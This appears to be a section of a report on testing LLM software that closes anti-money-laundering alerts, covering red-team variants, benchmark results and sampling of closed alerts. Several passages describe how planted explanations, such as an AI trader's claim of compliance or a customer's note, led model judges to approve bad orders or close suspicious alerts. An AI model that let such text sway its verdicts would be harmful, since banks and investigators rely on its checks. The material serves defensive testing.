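Evidence removal tests delete or blank one piece of evidence in a known case and check whether the decision changes as it should. Empty searches and failed searches need separate variants, since software might respond sensibly to an error message but accept an empty page as a valid result. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* points out that case files can also contain text from the customer or someone else with a motive to mislead. A firm should therefore test whether such text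 can manipulate the software.

### Setting the right answers and scoring the runs

Investigators should write down the right answer to every variant before anyone runs the software. If they wait, they may accept a wrong answer because the software explains it fluently. Two people should work out each answer, because experts disagree even about cases they have built themselves. In *SIR-Bench*, one security engineer labeled each case and a second reviewed it, and they disagreed on about 8% of the cases.

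For some variants, the right answer is "not enough evidence to close". The software passes if it retries the search, asks for the missing document or escalates the alert, and fails if it closes it. Closing even the harmless twin is a failure, because software that could not open last April's statements lacked the evidence to tell the twins apart. The firm should record that closure as unsupported rather than false.

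Each variant needs several runs, because a language model can give different answers to the same case. If software closes a suspicious case in 20% of runs, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and ten runs have an 11% chance of all missing it. Begimher and colleagues averaged ten runs over two weeks, and their results typically varied by one to three percentage points. Testers also need different cases, which repeated runs can't replace. If the software closes none of 30 different cases, the true closure rate for cases like them could still be nearly 10%.

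The firm should record the false closure rate for each variant and whether the reasons given match the evidence. *HESP* (Liu and Wang, 2026) set a strict standard for this in a simulated security environment, counting a verdict as verified only if it named the right cause and cited a current observation that no other cause would produce. Ruling out the alternatives wasn't enough. Under a similar rule, statements showing the same rise last April would support closing the garden centre's alert as seasonal trade, but a lack of earlier alerts would not.

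In one version of each task, Liu and Wang also made 15% of queries fail temporarily, as queries to a bank's systems might. The controlling software logs the failure, does not treat it as evidence and lets the agent try again. The agent can also decline to give a verdict. The researchers ran each of 24 tasks three times in every configuration. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-32B and 72B, did badly when they worked without a running record of the competing explanations. The 32B model called 25% of the incidents that needed action benign, and 22% of its citations were invalid. For the 72B model, the figures were 37% and 31%.

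### One case in four variants

This table gives illustrative results for the garden centre case. In this version, last April's statements are in the archive and show no spring rise, and the customer has no earlier alerts. The bank runs the original case and four variants ten times each.

| Change to the case | Right answer, set in advance | Runs ending in closure (of 10) | Usual reason for closing |
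|---|---|---|---|
| None | Escalate | 0 | |
| The request for last April's statements times out | Not enough evidence to close | 7 | Deposits match earlier years |
| The expected turnover field is blank | Escalate | 1 | Deposits fit the customer's profile |
| A new note records the owner's claim that April is always busy | Escalate | 4 | Seasonal trade, confirmed by the owner |
| A weekly rule raises two alerts with three deposits each | Escalate, after linking the two | 6 (both alerts) | A few deposits and no wider pattern |

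The software escalated the original case every time, so an ordinary accuracy test would have recorded a success. When requests for the statements timed out, it closed the alert in seven runs and gave a false reason, because it had not received the records for the earlier years. The bank would next check whether the error message reached the model. If it did, the model failed to act on it. If a search tool returned a blank page instead of the error, the model could not have detected the failure, and the tool needs fixing first.

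The owner's note reveals a different fault. In four runs, the software accepted the owner's claim even though it had the statements that contradict it. To distinguish this fault from a failure to find the statements, the bank needs logs of what the software retrieved as well as its final report. *AMLBench* keeps such logs and separately scores what an agent's queries returned and how much of the relevant material the agent kept.

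The single closure after the blank field could be chance, and the bank would need more cases to tell. The three runs that escalated after the time-out also need a closer look. Perhaps two of them mention the missing statements, while the third escalates only because cash businesses are risky. That run reached the right answer but would probably have closed the alert if the same search had failed for a customer who doesn't handle cash.

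The software closed the alert in 45% of runs, averaged over the four variants. The bank shouldn't report that average, because adding four variants that the software always gets right would halve it.

### Removing evidence from AML alerts

The closest published test in AML work, by Torres and colleagues, used alerts from synthetic data. They asked a language model for a decision with citations, removed an item it had cited as critical, and ran the model again. The model passed if it stopped citing the item and changed its reasoning or decision in the expected direction. It passed 39% of the time when given only the alert summary and some transactions, 57% with a retrieval system added, and 76% with the researchers' full system.

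Even the best version failed about a quarter of the time, because it either still relied on evidence that was gone or didn't adjust properly to its loss. The 76% may also overstate the full system's ability, because the system performs similar checks as part of its normal work.

This test also differs from a test for false closures in what counts as the right answer. If the test removes a cited payment to a high-risk company, the expected result is less suspicion. That is reasonable if the payment never happened. But if it did happen and the search missed it, software that closes the alert has made the mistake the bank is looking for. A bank that borrows the method must therefore decide whether each variant changes the facts or only hides them from the software.

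The method also starts from evidence the model cited, so it cannot find statements the software never requested. Investigators therefore have to choose some of the removals themselves.

Torres and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, asking for a small, plausible change to the facts that would flip the decision. The full system found a valid change for 58% of alerts, compared with 28% for the model without retrieval. For the garden centre, the alert might close if last April showed the same rise, which also tells an analyst what to look up. The researchers used a separate checker to decide whether a change was valid, which could be a set of rules or a model trained on existing labels. At a bank, a checker trained on old closures would bring back the problem the test is meant to avoid.

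As a control, the tests also included changes that should not affect the decision, such as reordering equivalent transactions. Without this control, software that changes its answers at random could appear to be responding to the evidence.

### Adding an innocent explanation

In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explanation makes a model more lenient. They used 256 orders that an AI trader had placed in a simulated market. Half of the orders broke the simulation's rules or limits, and four other models judged whether each order was acceptable. The simulation's rules determine the right answer, so nobody had to argue about the labels.

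Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 bad orders when it saw only the rules, the trader's position and the order. When it also saw the trader's reasoning and claim to have followed the rules, it wrongly approved 19. With that explanation still there, an explicit instruction to check the order cut the wrong approvals to 2. The model rejected none of the 128 good orders in any condition, so the instruction had not simply made it stricter about everything.

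The other three models, GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, showed no clear change from either the explanation or the instruction. Their rates of wrongly approving bad orders ranged from roughly 12% to 20%, with or without the explanation. A bank therefore can't assume that a weakness in one model exists in another, or that the same instruction will help both.

All the wrong approvals involved orders that exceeded the trader's cash, holdings or borrowing limit. A model can catch such orders by doing the arithmetic. A claim that April is always busy is harder to check, so an instruction to check might help less in AML work.

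Luo and colleagues also built a market surveillance test of 900 marked trades. Half belonged to a manipulation scheme such as spoofing, in which a trader places large orders and cancels them to mislead others. The four models found between 70.9% and 91.7% of the manipulative trades. Kimi K3 found the most, but only 59.5% of the trades it flagged were manipulative, compared with 50% if it had flagged every trade.

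The researchers got these results after replacing the traders' original names, which revealed their roles, with neutral ones. This cut the models' F1 scores by 8 to 18 percentage points. F1 combines how many manipulative trades a model finds with how often its flags are right. The trades were unchanged, so the models had been getting part of their score from the names. A bank would give away the answer in the same way if it named a test customer "Shell Company 3".

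### Fourteen missed incidents out of 475

*SIR-Bench* counts missed cases directly. Begimher and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tested their own agent on 794 cases, of which 475 were real attacks carried out in a test environment and 319 were false alarms. The agent missed 14 of the attacks (2.9%) and escalated 85 of the false alarms (27%). They compare this with an estimate that human analysts typically catch 85% to 90% of attacks, but that estimate comes from everyday operations, not the same cases.

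The agent missed about 1 of 135 password-guessing attacks, but 6 of 100 cases involving badly configured systems. A firm that looked only at the overall miss rate of 2.9% might let the agent close alerts about badly configured systems too freely.

Software can also achieve a low miss rate by escalating many alerts. If a bank's software escalated 27% of its 98,000 harmless alerts, investigators would have about 26,000 harmless alerts to review. Under pressure to reduce that number, the bank might adjust the software to close more alerts, and the 2.9% miss rate would no longer apply.

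The researchers wanted to know whether the agent had investigated each alert or only restated it, which they call alert parroting. Security engineers listed the new facts a good investigation of each case should find. The researchers report that the agent found 41.9% of them in the attack cases, although their figures for the four types of attack imply about 34%. For malicious files it found only 18%, because its logs didn't record what happened inside the machines. It still escalated 96% of those attacks, but also about half of the false alarms of the same type. With so little evidence, it was probably being cautious, as software that decides whether to close alerts should be.

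When judging the agent's reports, the researchers assume that no attack took place unless the agent produces concrete evidence beyond the alert. This guards against escalations that merely repeat the alert. A bank testing closures would need to assume the opposite and treat an alert as open until the software produces evidence for an innocent explanation.

*SIR-Bench* varies details such as names, regions, timing and the attacker's technique, but it doesn't deliberately hide evidence, and it leaves attempts to fool the agent to future work. The 2.9% miss rate was therefore measured under fairly favourable conditions.

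### How little of this anyone has published

*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, a July 2026 review, covers 49 sources, 18 of them on fraud and investigation. It found no test of a complete fraud review process against several kinds of attack under realistic conditions. As noted earlier, it also found few tests with human reviewers and few adversarial tests (attempts to fool the system).

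None of the fraud sources measured calibration, which is whether answers a system gives with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. Calibration matters a great deal if a bank automatically closes alerts above a certain confidence level. One of the most detailed studies in the review ran an agent on 500 credit card fraud investigations and checked the agent's evidence and logic, but its published evaluation included neither calibration nor adversarial tests.

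The review has a single author, so nobody checked how he classified the sources, and he stopped adding to the count in May 2026. He also warns that the review includes little about fraud at banks, and that firms may keep their tests private to avoid helping criminals. Some banks may well have run good red-team tests that outsiders can't learn from.

He proposes a study in which attackers adapt over repeated rounds. It would report a failure rate for each kind of attack and measure how well the system recovers after a fix. He also wants a controlled experiment on whether AI case summaries make reviewers more accurate or only more trusting. A firm could reuse its red-team variants for such an experiment by seeding them into its reviewers' queues.

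### From test results to live use

A closure rate from a red-team test is not the false closure rate in live use, because the tester chose how often each problem occurs. To convert one into the other, a bank would have to know how common each situation is:

live false closure rate = the sum, over all situations, of (share of suspicious alerts in that situation × share of those that the software closes)

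Suppose that requests for statements time out for 3% of the bank's 2,000 suspicious alerts, and that 15% involve activity split over several alerts. If the closure rates in the garden centre table held across many cases, time-outs would cause 42 false closures a year and splitting would cause 180. Splitting would be the more urgent problem, even though the software wrongly closed a slightly smaller share of those cases in the test.

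The bank can count time-outs in its logs, but it would have to recognise split activity or false explanations before it could count them. Red-team tests are therefore better at showing how the software fails than how often.

Constructed cases may also be too easy. Someone who invents a laundering scheme tends to include the clues an investigator would look for, which real criminals have no reason to do. In Luo and colleagues' surveillance test, a simple statistical model had an F1 score of 89.2%, while none of the four language models scored above 71%. The statistical model had trained on 900 labeled trades from the same generator as the test cases. It identified two of the five types of manipulation perfectly, but real manipulation is unlikely to be so regular.

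Other test cases are too odd. Begimher and colleagues used a language model to write variants of their security incidents, and engineers rejected about 15% because the sequence of events was unrealistic or left too little evidence. Torres and colleagues warn that even a change that looks small can be implausible in practice. If a bank deletes a customer's entire file, for instance, the software may escalate the case because it is so strange, and the bank learns nothing about how the software handles ordinary gaps in a file. Some cases are unfair because the models lack necessary information. In the surveillance test, one type of manipulation depended on when a trading period ended, and the models never received that information.

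Torres and colleagues suggest moving from synthetic cases to a bank's own past alerts, with the software running in the background so that its decisions have no effect. The gaps and customers would be more realistic, but unless investigators re-examined the alerts, the bank would again be comparing the software's decisions with its own earlier ones.

Tests also lose value with reuse. If the bank sets its software to escalate whenever a request for statements times out, the software will pass the garden centre variant next time, but it may still close alerts when a search for related accounts times out. Its new score would then overstate how much it has improved. The same happens if a supplier sees the test cases and adjusts its product to them.

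A bank can slow this down by keeping some test cases from the people who tune the software and by adding new cases from recent SARs. Luo and colleagues kept their pilot scenarios separate from those in the final test. Liu and Wang set the rules for each of their four studies before running it, so they couldn't adjust the scoring after seeing the results.

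## How should closed alerts be sampled to find the ones that were wrong?

A bank can estimate how many suspicious alerts it closed by reopening a random sample of its closures and investigating them again. The bank in the earlier example closed 80,000 alerts in a year, and 400 of them were suspicious. It doesn't know which, and it can't reinvestigate them all. A sample of a few hundred will often include none of the 400. If the bank picks the alerts badly or adds up the results wrongly, its estimate can also be several times too high or too low. The estimate also assumes that whoever reopens an alert judges it correctly, which isn't always the case.

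### Listing every way an alert can close

A sample gives no information about closures that it could never have included. The bank therefore needs a list of every route by which an alert can close, and it should sample each one:

- Software closes the alert by itself.
- An analyst confirms a closure that software recommended.
- An analyst closes the alert after investigating it without a recommendation.
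- A rule merges the alert with an earlier one or deletes it as a duplicate.
- Staff close a batch of alerts together, perhaps because they blame a faulty rule.
- An investigator closes the case at Level 2 without a report.

Ways of closing an alert that staff don't think of as decisions are the easiest to forget. Some UBS reviewers closed alerts as "generated in error", and someone listing the firm's closures might have left these out because they never seemed to be proper alerts.

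Counting alerts helps a bank find routes out of the queue that nobody has listed. If the monitoring system raised 100,000 alerts, and the bank can account for 20,000 escalations and 77,000 closures with none still open, then 3,000 alerts left by one or more of these routes. The count won't reveal suppression rules like U.S. Bank's, which stopped repeat alerts for 90 days, because such rules act before an alert exists, so a bank has to test them separately.

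The bank should pick the sample with random numbers. Analysts who choose the cases themselves may avoid the long files, and a sample of the first 20 closures every Monday leaves out alerts closed on other days.

Whoever reopens an alert should judge the closure on the evidence that was available or obtainable at the time. If a newspaper article six months later accuses the garden centre's owner of money laundering, the bank should act on it, but the article doesn't make the closure wrong.

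### How many alerts should the bank reopen?

None of the American guidance described earlier sets a sample size. A percentage, such as 1% of closures, is a poor way for a bank to set one, because the reliability of the result depends on the number of alerts sampled and hardly at all on the percentage.

If the bank reopens 300 of its 80,000 closures at random, and 0.5% of all its closures are wrong, the chance that it finds no errors is 0.995^300, or about 22%. A small bank with 1,000 closures, five of them wrong, could also reopen 300 at random. Its sample would cover 30% of closures instead of 0.4%, but the chance of finding no errors would only fall to about 17%. Under a rule to reopen 1% of closures, the small bank would reopen ten and have about a 95% chance of finding no errors.

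The formula for the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, shows why:

standard error of the estimated rate = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of closures that are wrong and n is the number of alerts in the sample. The formula leaves out the total number of closures, N. Multiplying the result by √(1 − n ÷ N) corrects for this, but for 300 alerts out of 80,000 the factor is 0.998, so the result barely changes. Halving the error takes four times as many alerts, because n is under a square root.

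If a sample of n closed alerts contains no errors, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is about 3 ÷ n. This is called the rule of three. For 300 alerts, the limit is 1%, or 800 of the bank's closures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happened.

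The rule comes from asking how high the error rate could be before a clean sample became very unlikely. If the rate is p, the chance that n closures are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the exact limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

For 300 alerts, the exact answer is 0.99%, so the shortcut is very close. It works well for samples of more than about 30.

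A sample of 300 closed alerts with no errors is therefore weak reassurance. The bank found 1,600 suspicious alerts among those it escalated, so if it had also closed 800 suspicious ones, it would have missed a third of the total.

The same reasoning gives the sample a bank needs for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong closure:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If 0.5% of a bank's 80,000 closed alerts were wrong, a random sample of 598 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but it wouldn't give a good estimate of how many there were. The sample would contain three wrong closures on average but could easily contain one or five, and the bank would then estimate a total of about 130 or 670 instead of 400. For a sample of n alerts, the 95% upper limit on the error rate rises from about 3 ÷ n with no errors to 4.7 ÷ n with one and 6.3 ÷ n with two.

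*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit as the estimate, though it may seem prudent, can backfire in later calculations. It recommends using whatever else is known about the rate. If last year's sample of 600 contained three errors and little has changed since, a clean sample of 300 this year suggests a rate of about 3 in 900, or 0.33%, which is between this year's observed rate of zero and the upper limit of 1%.

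Adding several upper limits together gives an even more pessimistic result, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains. Suppose a bank has ten closure routes with 8,000 alerts each, and reopens 60 from each without finding an error. The upper limit for each route is 5%, or 400 alerts, so the ten limits add up to 4,000. If the bank treats the same reopened alerts as one sample of 600, the limit is 0.5%, or 400 alerts in total. The number of errors would approach 4,000 only if every route were near its worst case at the same time.

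Consultants and software suppliers often describe a sample by its margin of error. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, complain about this habit in legal document searches. They point out that "±5% at a 95% confidence level" just means a sample of 385 cases, and that ±2% means about 2,400. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399 among people who do such searches.

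The ±2% applies to the share of closures that are wrong, not to the false closure rate. If the bank reopened 2,400 alerts and found 12 errors, it would estimate 400 wrong closures overall, with a plausible range of roughly 170 to 630. Its false closure rate could then be from about 10% to 28%. Grossman and Cormack conclude that samples of this size may expose a major failure but can't guarantee success.

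### Splitting the closures by risk

The bank can get a better estimate from the same number of alerts if it has some idea where the errors are. Suppose its software gives every alert a risk score. The 8,000 closures with the highest scores include 300 of the errors (3.75% of those closures), while the other 72,000 include only 100 (0.14%). The bank reopens 300 alerts from each group, a method called stratified sampling.

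Each high-scoring alert in the sample stands for 8,000 ÷ 300, or about 27, closures. Each low-scoring one stands for 72,000 ÷ 300, or 240. These numbers are the weights, and they turn the two samples into one estimate:

estimated wrong closures = (8,000 ÷ 300 × errors in the high-scoring sample) + (72,000 ÷ 300 × errors in the low-scoring sample)

If the bank finds 11 errors in the first sample and one in the second, its estimate is 293 + 240 = 533, which is somewhat too high. If it forgot the weights, it would conclude from 12 errors in 600 alerts that 2% of all closures were wrong, and report 1,600. That is four times the true number, because half of the sample came from a group that makes up only a tenth of the closures.

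The standard error of the total depends on how the bank divides its 600 alerts:

| How the bank picks 600 alerts | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|
| At random from all 80,000 | 230 |
| 60 high-scoring and 540 low-scoring, in proportion to group size | 228 |
| 300 from each group | 178 |
| 217 high-scoring and 383 low-scoring, the best possible split | 172 |
| 500 high-scoring and 100 low-scoring | 277 |

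To get these figures, one works out the following for each group, adds the two results and takes the square root:

(number of closures in the group)² × p × (1 − p) ÷ n

With 300 alerts sampled from each group, the variance of the estimate is about 7,700 for the high-scoring closures and 24,000 for the low-scoring ones. The low-scoring group has a quarter of the errors but accounts for three quarters of the total variance. About 66% of the time, its sample contains no errors and the estimate for the group is zero. One error makes the estimate 240 and two make it 480, so it can never be close to the true figure of 100.

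If the bank spent most of its effort on the alerts with the highest risk scores, as in the last row of the table, it would find about 19 wrong closures, compared with three in a purely random sample. But its estimate of the total number of wrong closures would be worse than the one from the random sample.

The best split depends on error rates that the bank doesn't yet know, so it would first have to estimate them from last year's results or a small pilot. The bank could also divide the closures by something other than risk score. For example, it might separate the alerts where the software's searches returned nothing, given what happened in ALERT-BENCH after empty searches.

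Even a standard error of 178 is large when the total is 400 wrong closures. The plausible range would run from about 50 to 750, which means a false closure rate between 3% and 32%. A bank that wants a usable figure should expect to reopen thousands of alerts.

### Random samples and targeted samples

To find wrong closures and not just count them, a bank should look where it expects them. It might reopen every closure where a search timed out, or every closed alert on a customer who later became the subject of a SAR. Reviewing these alerts finds far more wrong closures per hour than reviewing a random sample.

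But the results of a targeted search can't be applied to other closures. Suppose the bank reopens all 200 closures where a search timed out and finds that 30 were wrong. If it applied that 15% error rate to all 80,000 closures, it would estimate 12,000 errors, six times the number of suspicious alerts it had all year. Likewise, nobody could apply the 50% from U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests to everything that bank had ignored. A targeted search that finds no errors also doesn't show that the other closures were correct.

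The bank can combine results from both kinds of sample into one estimate if it keeps the samples separate. It reopened all 200 timed-out closures, so the 30 errors found there are a full count and each has a weight of 1. A random sample then covers the other 79,800 closures. If 300 of those are sampled and one is an error, it represents 266 errors, and the estimated total is 296. Alerts that an investigator picked on a hunch have no correct weight, so the errors found among them give only a minimum, though each may still require a late SAR.

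### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have argued for years about the same problem in large lawsuits, where each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests and may have millions to search. With technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents by how likely they are to be relevant, and people read only those near the top. To estimate what they missed, lawyers use an elusion test, in which they take a random sample of the discarded documents (the null set) and count how many in the sample are relevant.

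Elusion is usually defined as the fraction of documents identified as non-relevant that are actually relevant. The definition comes from a glossary that Grossman and Cormack published in 2013, which the court cites in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) gives the formula as false negatives divided by the sum of false negatives and true negatives. For a bank, this is the false omission rate. Lawyers also use recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found, which corresponds to 100% minus the false closure rate.

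In Deal Genius v. O2COOL, a case published by FindLaw, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents from a discarded pile of 590,706 and found two relevant ones. At that rate, the whole pile would contain about 490 missed documents. But because the sample contained only two, the true number could plausibly be from 60 to 1,800.

Elusion tests are popular partly because they save work. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, a professional association for people who handle electronic evidence, explains that when relevant documents are rare, a random sample of the whole collection must be very large to include a useful number of them. In City of Rockford, the judge ordered an elusion test even though the parties had agreed to search by keyword. He found the burden reasonable, according to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*.

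The main criticism is that lawyers often sample only the documents nobody read. The people who read the others also reject some, and they make mistakes. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, who has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in several large cases, gives an invented example with five million documents:

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
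|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read them and accepted them | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| People read them and rejected them | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read them | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

The elusion test uses only the last row, so its recall figure of 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%, depends on every human decision being correct. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%, because about half of the relevant documents were among those that people had read and rejected. A bank would make the same mistake if it sampled its auto-closures, found few errors and assumed that its analysts had closed the other alerts correctly.

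Forrest also cites a real case from June 2026. The law firm Redgrave studied a review in which the elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert then read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier decisions, which put recall at 64%.

O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, compared the two kinds of test on 169,000 documents from an Irish lawsuit over a failed insurance company. On five of six topics, the elusion test estimated recall 16 to 36 percentage points higher than a blind sample of every group did. On one of those topics, the elusion test gave 91% and the blind sample gave 55%. When an independent reviewer read the same elusion sample, the estimate was 40%. On the sixth topic, the elusion test was 14 points too low. Grossman and Cormack,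 who took part in the study, weren't neutral, because they had developed a competitor to the tool under test. But Redgrave's figures support the same conclusion.

The usual model for a fuller test is a court order, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. It calls for a sample of 500 documents that the review accepted, 500 that people rejected and 2,000 that software excluded. An expert reads all 3,000 in one mixed pile, without being told which group each document came from or what anyone decided about it. The lawyers then scale up each count by the size of its group, as in Forrest's table.

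The order describes a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but it also requires the parties to consider whether the missed documents add something new or mostly repeat what they already have. A bank should likewise examine what its wrong closures contain as well as count them, since 400 unrelated small cases and 400 alerts on one laundering network would give the same error rate.

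Forrest reports that courts have since required the same three samples in lawsuits over Uber and insulin prices. In the insulin case, Express Scripts wanted to leave out documents that had gone through quality control. The judge doubted that the resulting recall figures would be reliable, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025). A bank that leaves out closures a supervisor has already approved would be doing much the same thing. In a *Joint Status Report* (2026) filed in July, the two sides in another lawsuit still disagreed about how to validate the software.

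EDRM's *FOMO and eDiscovery* (2019), which defends the companies that have to hand over documents, argues that a well-trained system with 80% recall is very unlikely to have missed an important fact, and that the documents it discards rarely contain anything significant. That may be right for lawsuits, where several emails often record the same fact, but it is less convincing for money laundering, where one closed alert may be the only sign of what a customer is doing.

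Grossman and Cormack also warn against measuring only one stage of a search. If keywords find 70% of the relevant documents, software finds 80% of those and human reviewers accept 75% of the relevant ones it finds, only 42% get through. The bank in the example escalates 80% of its suspicious alerts, and even a perfect sample of closed alerts would measure only that stage. If the bank's monitoring raised alerts on only 70% of suspicious activity, and its investigators reported only 75% of the escalated cases that deserved a report, the authorities would receive reports on about 42% of the suspicious activity.

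### Sampling again after a change

An error rate measured last year may no longer apply. A new model version, an edited instruction, or a change in the data, like the relabeled wires at UBS, can change which alerts the software closes. The bank should take a new sample after each such change.

Routine sampling is too small to show quickly that an update has raised the error rate. A bank that reopens 50 closed alerts a month will have reviewed 600 by the end of the year, which is useful for an annual estimate. But if an update in June tripled the error rate from 0.5% to 1.5%, June's sample would have a 47% chance of containing no errors.

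An extra sample of 300 closed alerts, taken straight after the update, would do better. If the bank investigated the update whenever it found four or more errors in that sample, it would detect the tripled error rate about two times in three. It would also raise a false alarm after about 7% of harmless updates.

The bank can learn more by running the old and new versions on the same past alerts, with each file restored to its state on the day of the alert. If both versions close an alert, the closure may be wrong, but the update didn't cause the mistake. New false closures can only be among the alerts that the old version escalated and the new version closes. If there are 1,000 of these, reopening 300 will reveal much more about the update than reopening 300 closures at random.

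Some legal teams sample their discarded documents and stop the review if they find nothing relevant, a rule known as "accept on zero". If they find something, they continue the review and sample again later. Lewis and colleagues point out that with repeated testing, the review is more likely to stop when a lucky sample makes the results look too good.

A bank could make the same mistake by approving an update once a sample of 300 closures contains no errors. If the error rate is 0.5%, each sample has a 22% chance of passing. If the bank adjusts the software after each failure but the error rate stays the same, it has a 53% chance of passing within three attempts and 72% within five. The last sample would look like good evidence on its own. The bank should therefore decide in advance how many samples it will take, and report the failures along with the pass.

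### Sending some alerts to full investigation before they close

When a bank reopens an alert months later, the evidence may be gone, as UBS found. A bank can avoid the delay by picking some alerts at random just before they close and sending them to full investigation. If it diverts 1% of its 80,000 closures a year, investigators will get 800 extra cases, including about four suspicious alerts that the bank would otherwise have closed.

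Each diverted alert has a weight of 100, because it had a 1 in 100 chance of selection. Investigators should receive these alerts mixed in with ordinary escalations and without the proposed closure. If they knew which alerts the software had marked for closure, they would expect those alerts to be harmless.

Random diversion also gives the bank better examples for training and testing its software, because ordinary operations produce a very selective set. In *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), which tests a money-laundering detector on simulated payments, only 14.5% of criminal payments ever receive a confirmed label. Schemes designed to evade detection are confirmed about half as often as standard ones, so software trained on confirmed cases will get too few examples of the schemes that are hardest to catch. These figures come from the design of the simulation, so they illustrate the problem but don't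 measure it at a real bank.

Waiting for the authorities to identify wrongly closed alerts won't help much. *AMLgentex* (2025), which describes a tool for generating artificial money-laundering data, notes that even when a reported case ends in a conviction, the bank rarely finds out promptly, if at all.

In the earlier example of seasonal businesses, the bank escalated only 50 of the 350 suspicious alerts and closed the other 300. If it had diverted a random 5% of its closures to full investigation, it would have found about 15 of the 300. Each would count as 20 alerts, because one in 20 closures was sampled, and adding the 50 escalated alerts would give an estimate of about 350, the correct total. The bank needs to use the same weights when it trains a model, or those 15 cases will have little effect on it.

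Randomly selecting cases to divert removes the bias in which cases get investigated, but it doesn't improve the investigations, so their findings are still uncertain. In *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of money laundering at an insurer, the laundering labels rest on limited internal investigations. Staff carried these out without informing the customer and got no systematic feedback from the authorities.

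The other objection is that random sampling takes up reviewers' time. One of the document review tools that O'Halloran and colleagues tested filled 10% of its queue with randomly chosen documents. They criticise this because it made people read many irrelevant documents, often very similar to ones they had already rejected. The supplier has since let users turn the feature off. But O'Halloran and colleagues wanted to find relevant documents with as little effort as possible, whereas a bank diverts alerts to find out what its software gets wrong.

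Randomly sampled cases can also be useful as training data. *Machine learning methods to detect money laundering in the Bitcoin blockchain* (2020) found that choosing transactions to label at random worked about as well as more sophisticated methods.

A bank can keep the cost down by diverting a larger share of the alerts that are likely to be closed wrongly. For example, it could investigate 5% of the 8,000 high-scoring closures and 0.5% of the 72,000 low-scoring ones. That makes 760 cases, with weights of 20 and 200 respectively. The rate for low-scoring alerts should never fall to zero, because the bank could not then discover that its scores were wrong.

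## How can a firm tell whether its reviewers catch false closures?

A sample of closed alerts gives a useful error rate only if the people who recheck them can recognise a wrong closure. The analysts who confirm the software's closures every day may also miss wrong ones. A bank can test both groups, but it first has to decide what a second review involves, because a reviewer who reads only the file the first reviewer read will miss whatever that file lacks.

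### What should the second reviewer look at?

The quickest way to recheck the garden centre's alert is to read the closed file, including its summary, and decide whether the closure makes sense. In a blind re-review, the bank hides the first decision and its reasons so that a second reviewer has to reach their own conclusion, though that reviewer may still rely on the documents the agent collected. A fresh investigation also repeats the search for evidence.

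| Fault in the original closure | Reading the file | Blind re-review of the same documents | Fresh, blind investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent added up the deposits wrongly | Likely to find it | Likely to find it | Likely to find it |
| The summary explains away deposits that don't fit spring trade | May accept the explanation | Better chance | Better chance |
| Two old alerts are filed under the owner's previous customer number | No chance | No chance | Finds them if the new search is different |

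The condition in the last cell matters because repeating the agent's search would return the same empty result. Searching by name, address or tax number might find the old alerts.

The best evidence on hiding the first decision comes from breast screening, where two people read each mammogram. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used records on 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader had recalled a woman for more tests, second readers who could see this also recalled her 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for those who couldn't. When the first reader had cleared her, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way. (These figures are for a woman's first screening.)

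Closing an alert is like clearing a woman at screening, so this suggests that blinding might do little for a bank. But first readers cleared about 95% of the women, so second readers would have expected a clearance even when they couldn't see the first reader's decision. The study also compared screening centres that had chosen their own practices and may have differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which blinded double reading found 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for unblinded reading, but led to more biopsies of harmless lumps. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts missed far more attacks when they saw a wrong clearance, which came with a written explanation. A bank should therefore hide the agent's summary from reviewers as well as its decision.

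Blinding can also fail in practice. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that British reporting systems let second readers unblind themselves, so a firm should check what its own software hides. At a bank, a queue called "QA of closed alerts" would reveal the first decision even if the case file did not.

A bank that can't afford fresh investigations for its whole sample could have reviewers read every file in the sample and pick some at random for reinvestigation. The files picked should include some where the reader saw nothing wrong, because otherwise the bank can't learn what reading alone misses.

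### Where would the right answer come from?

Even a fresh investigation ends in an opinion, since a suspicious activity report (SAR) records only suspicion and the authorities seldom confirm it. In *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful these reports are, so FinCEN can't pass the information on. In an earlier report with the same main title, GAO found that banks got some feedback, but not regularly or broadly.

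Better feedback would help only with the reports that banks file, because a wrongly closed alert produces no report for the police to comment on.

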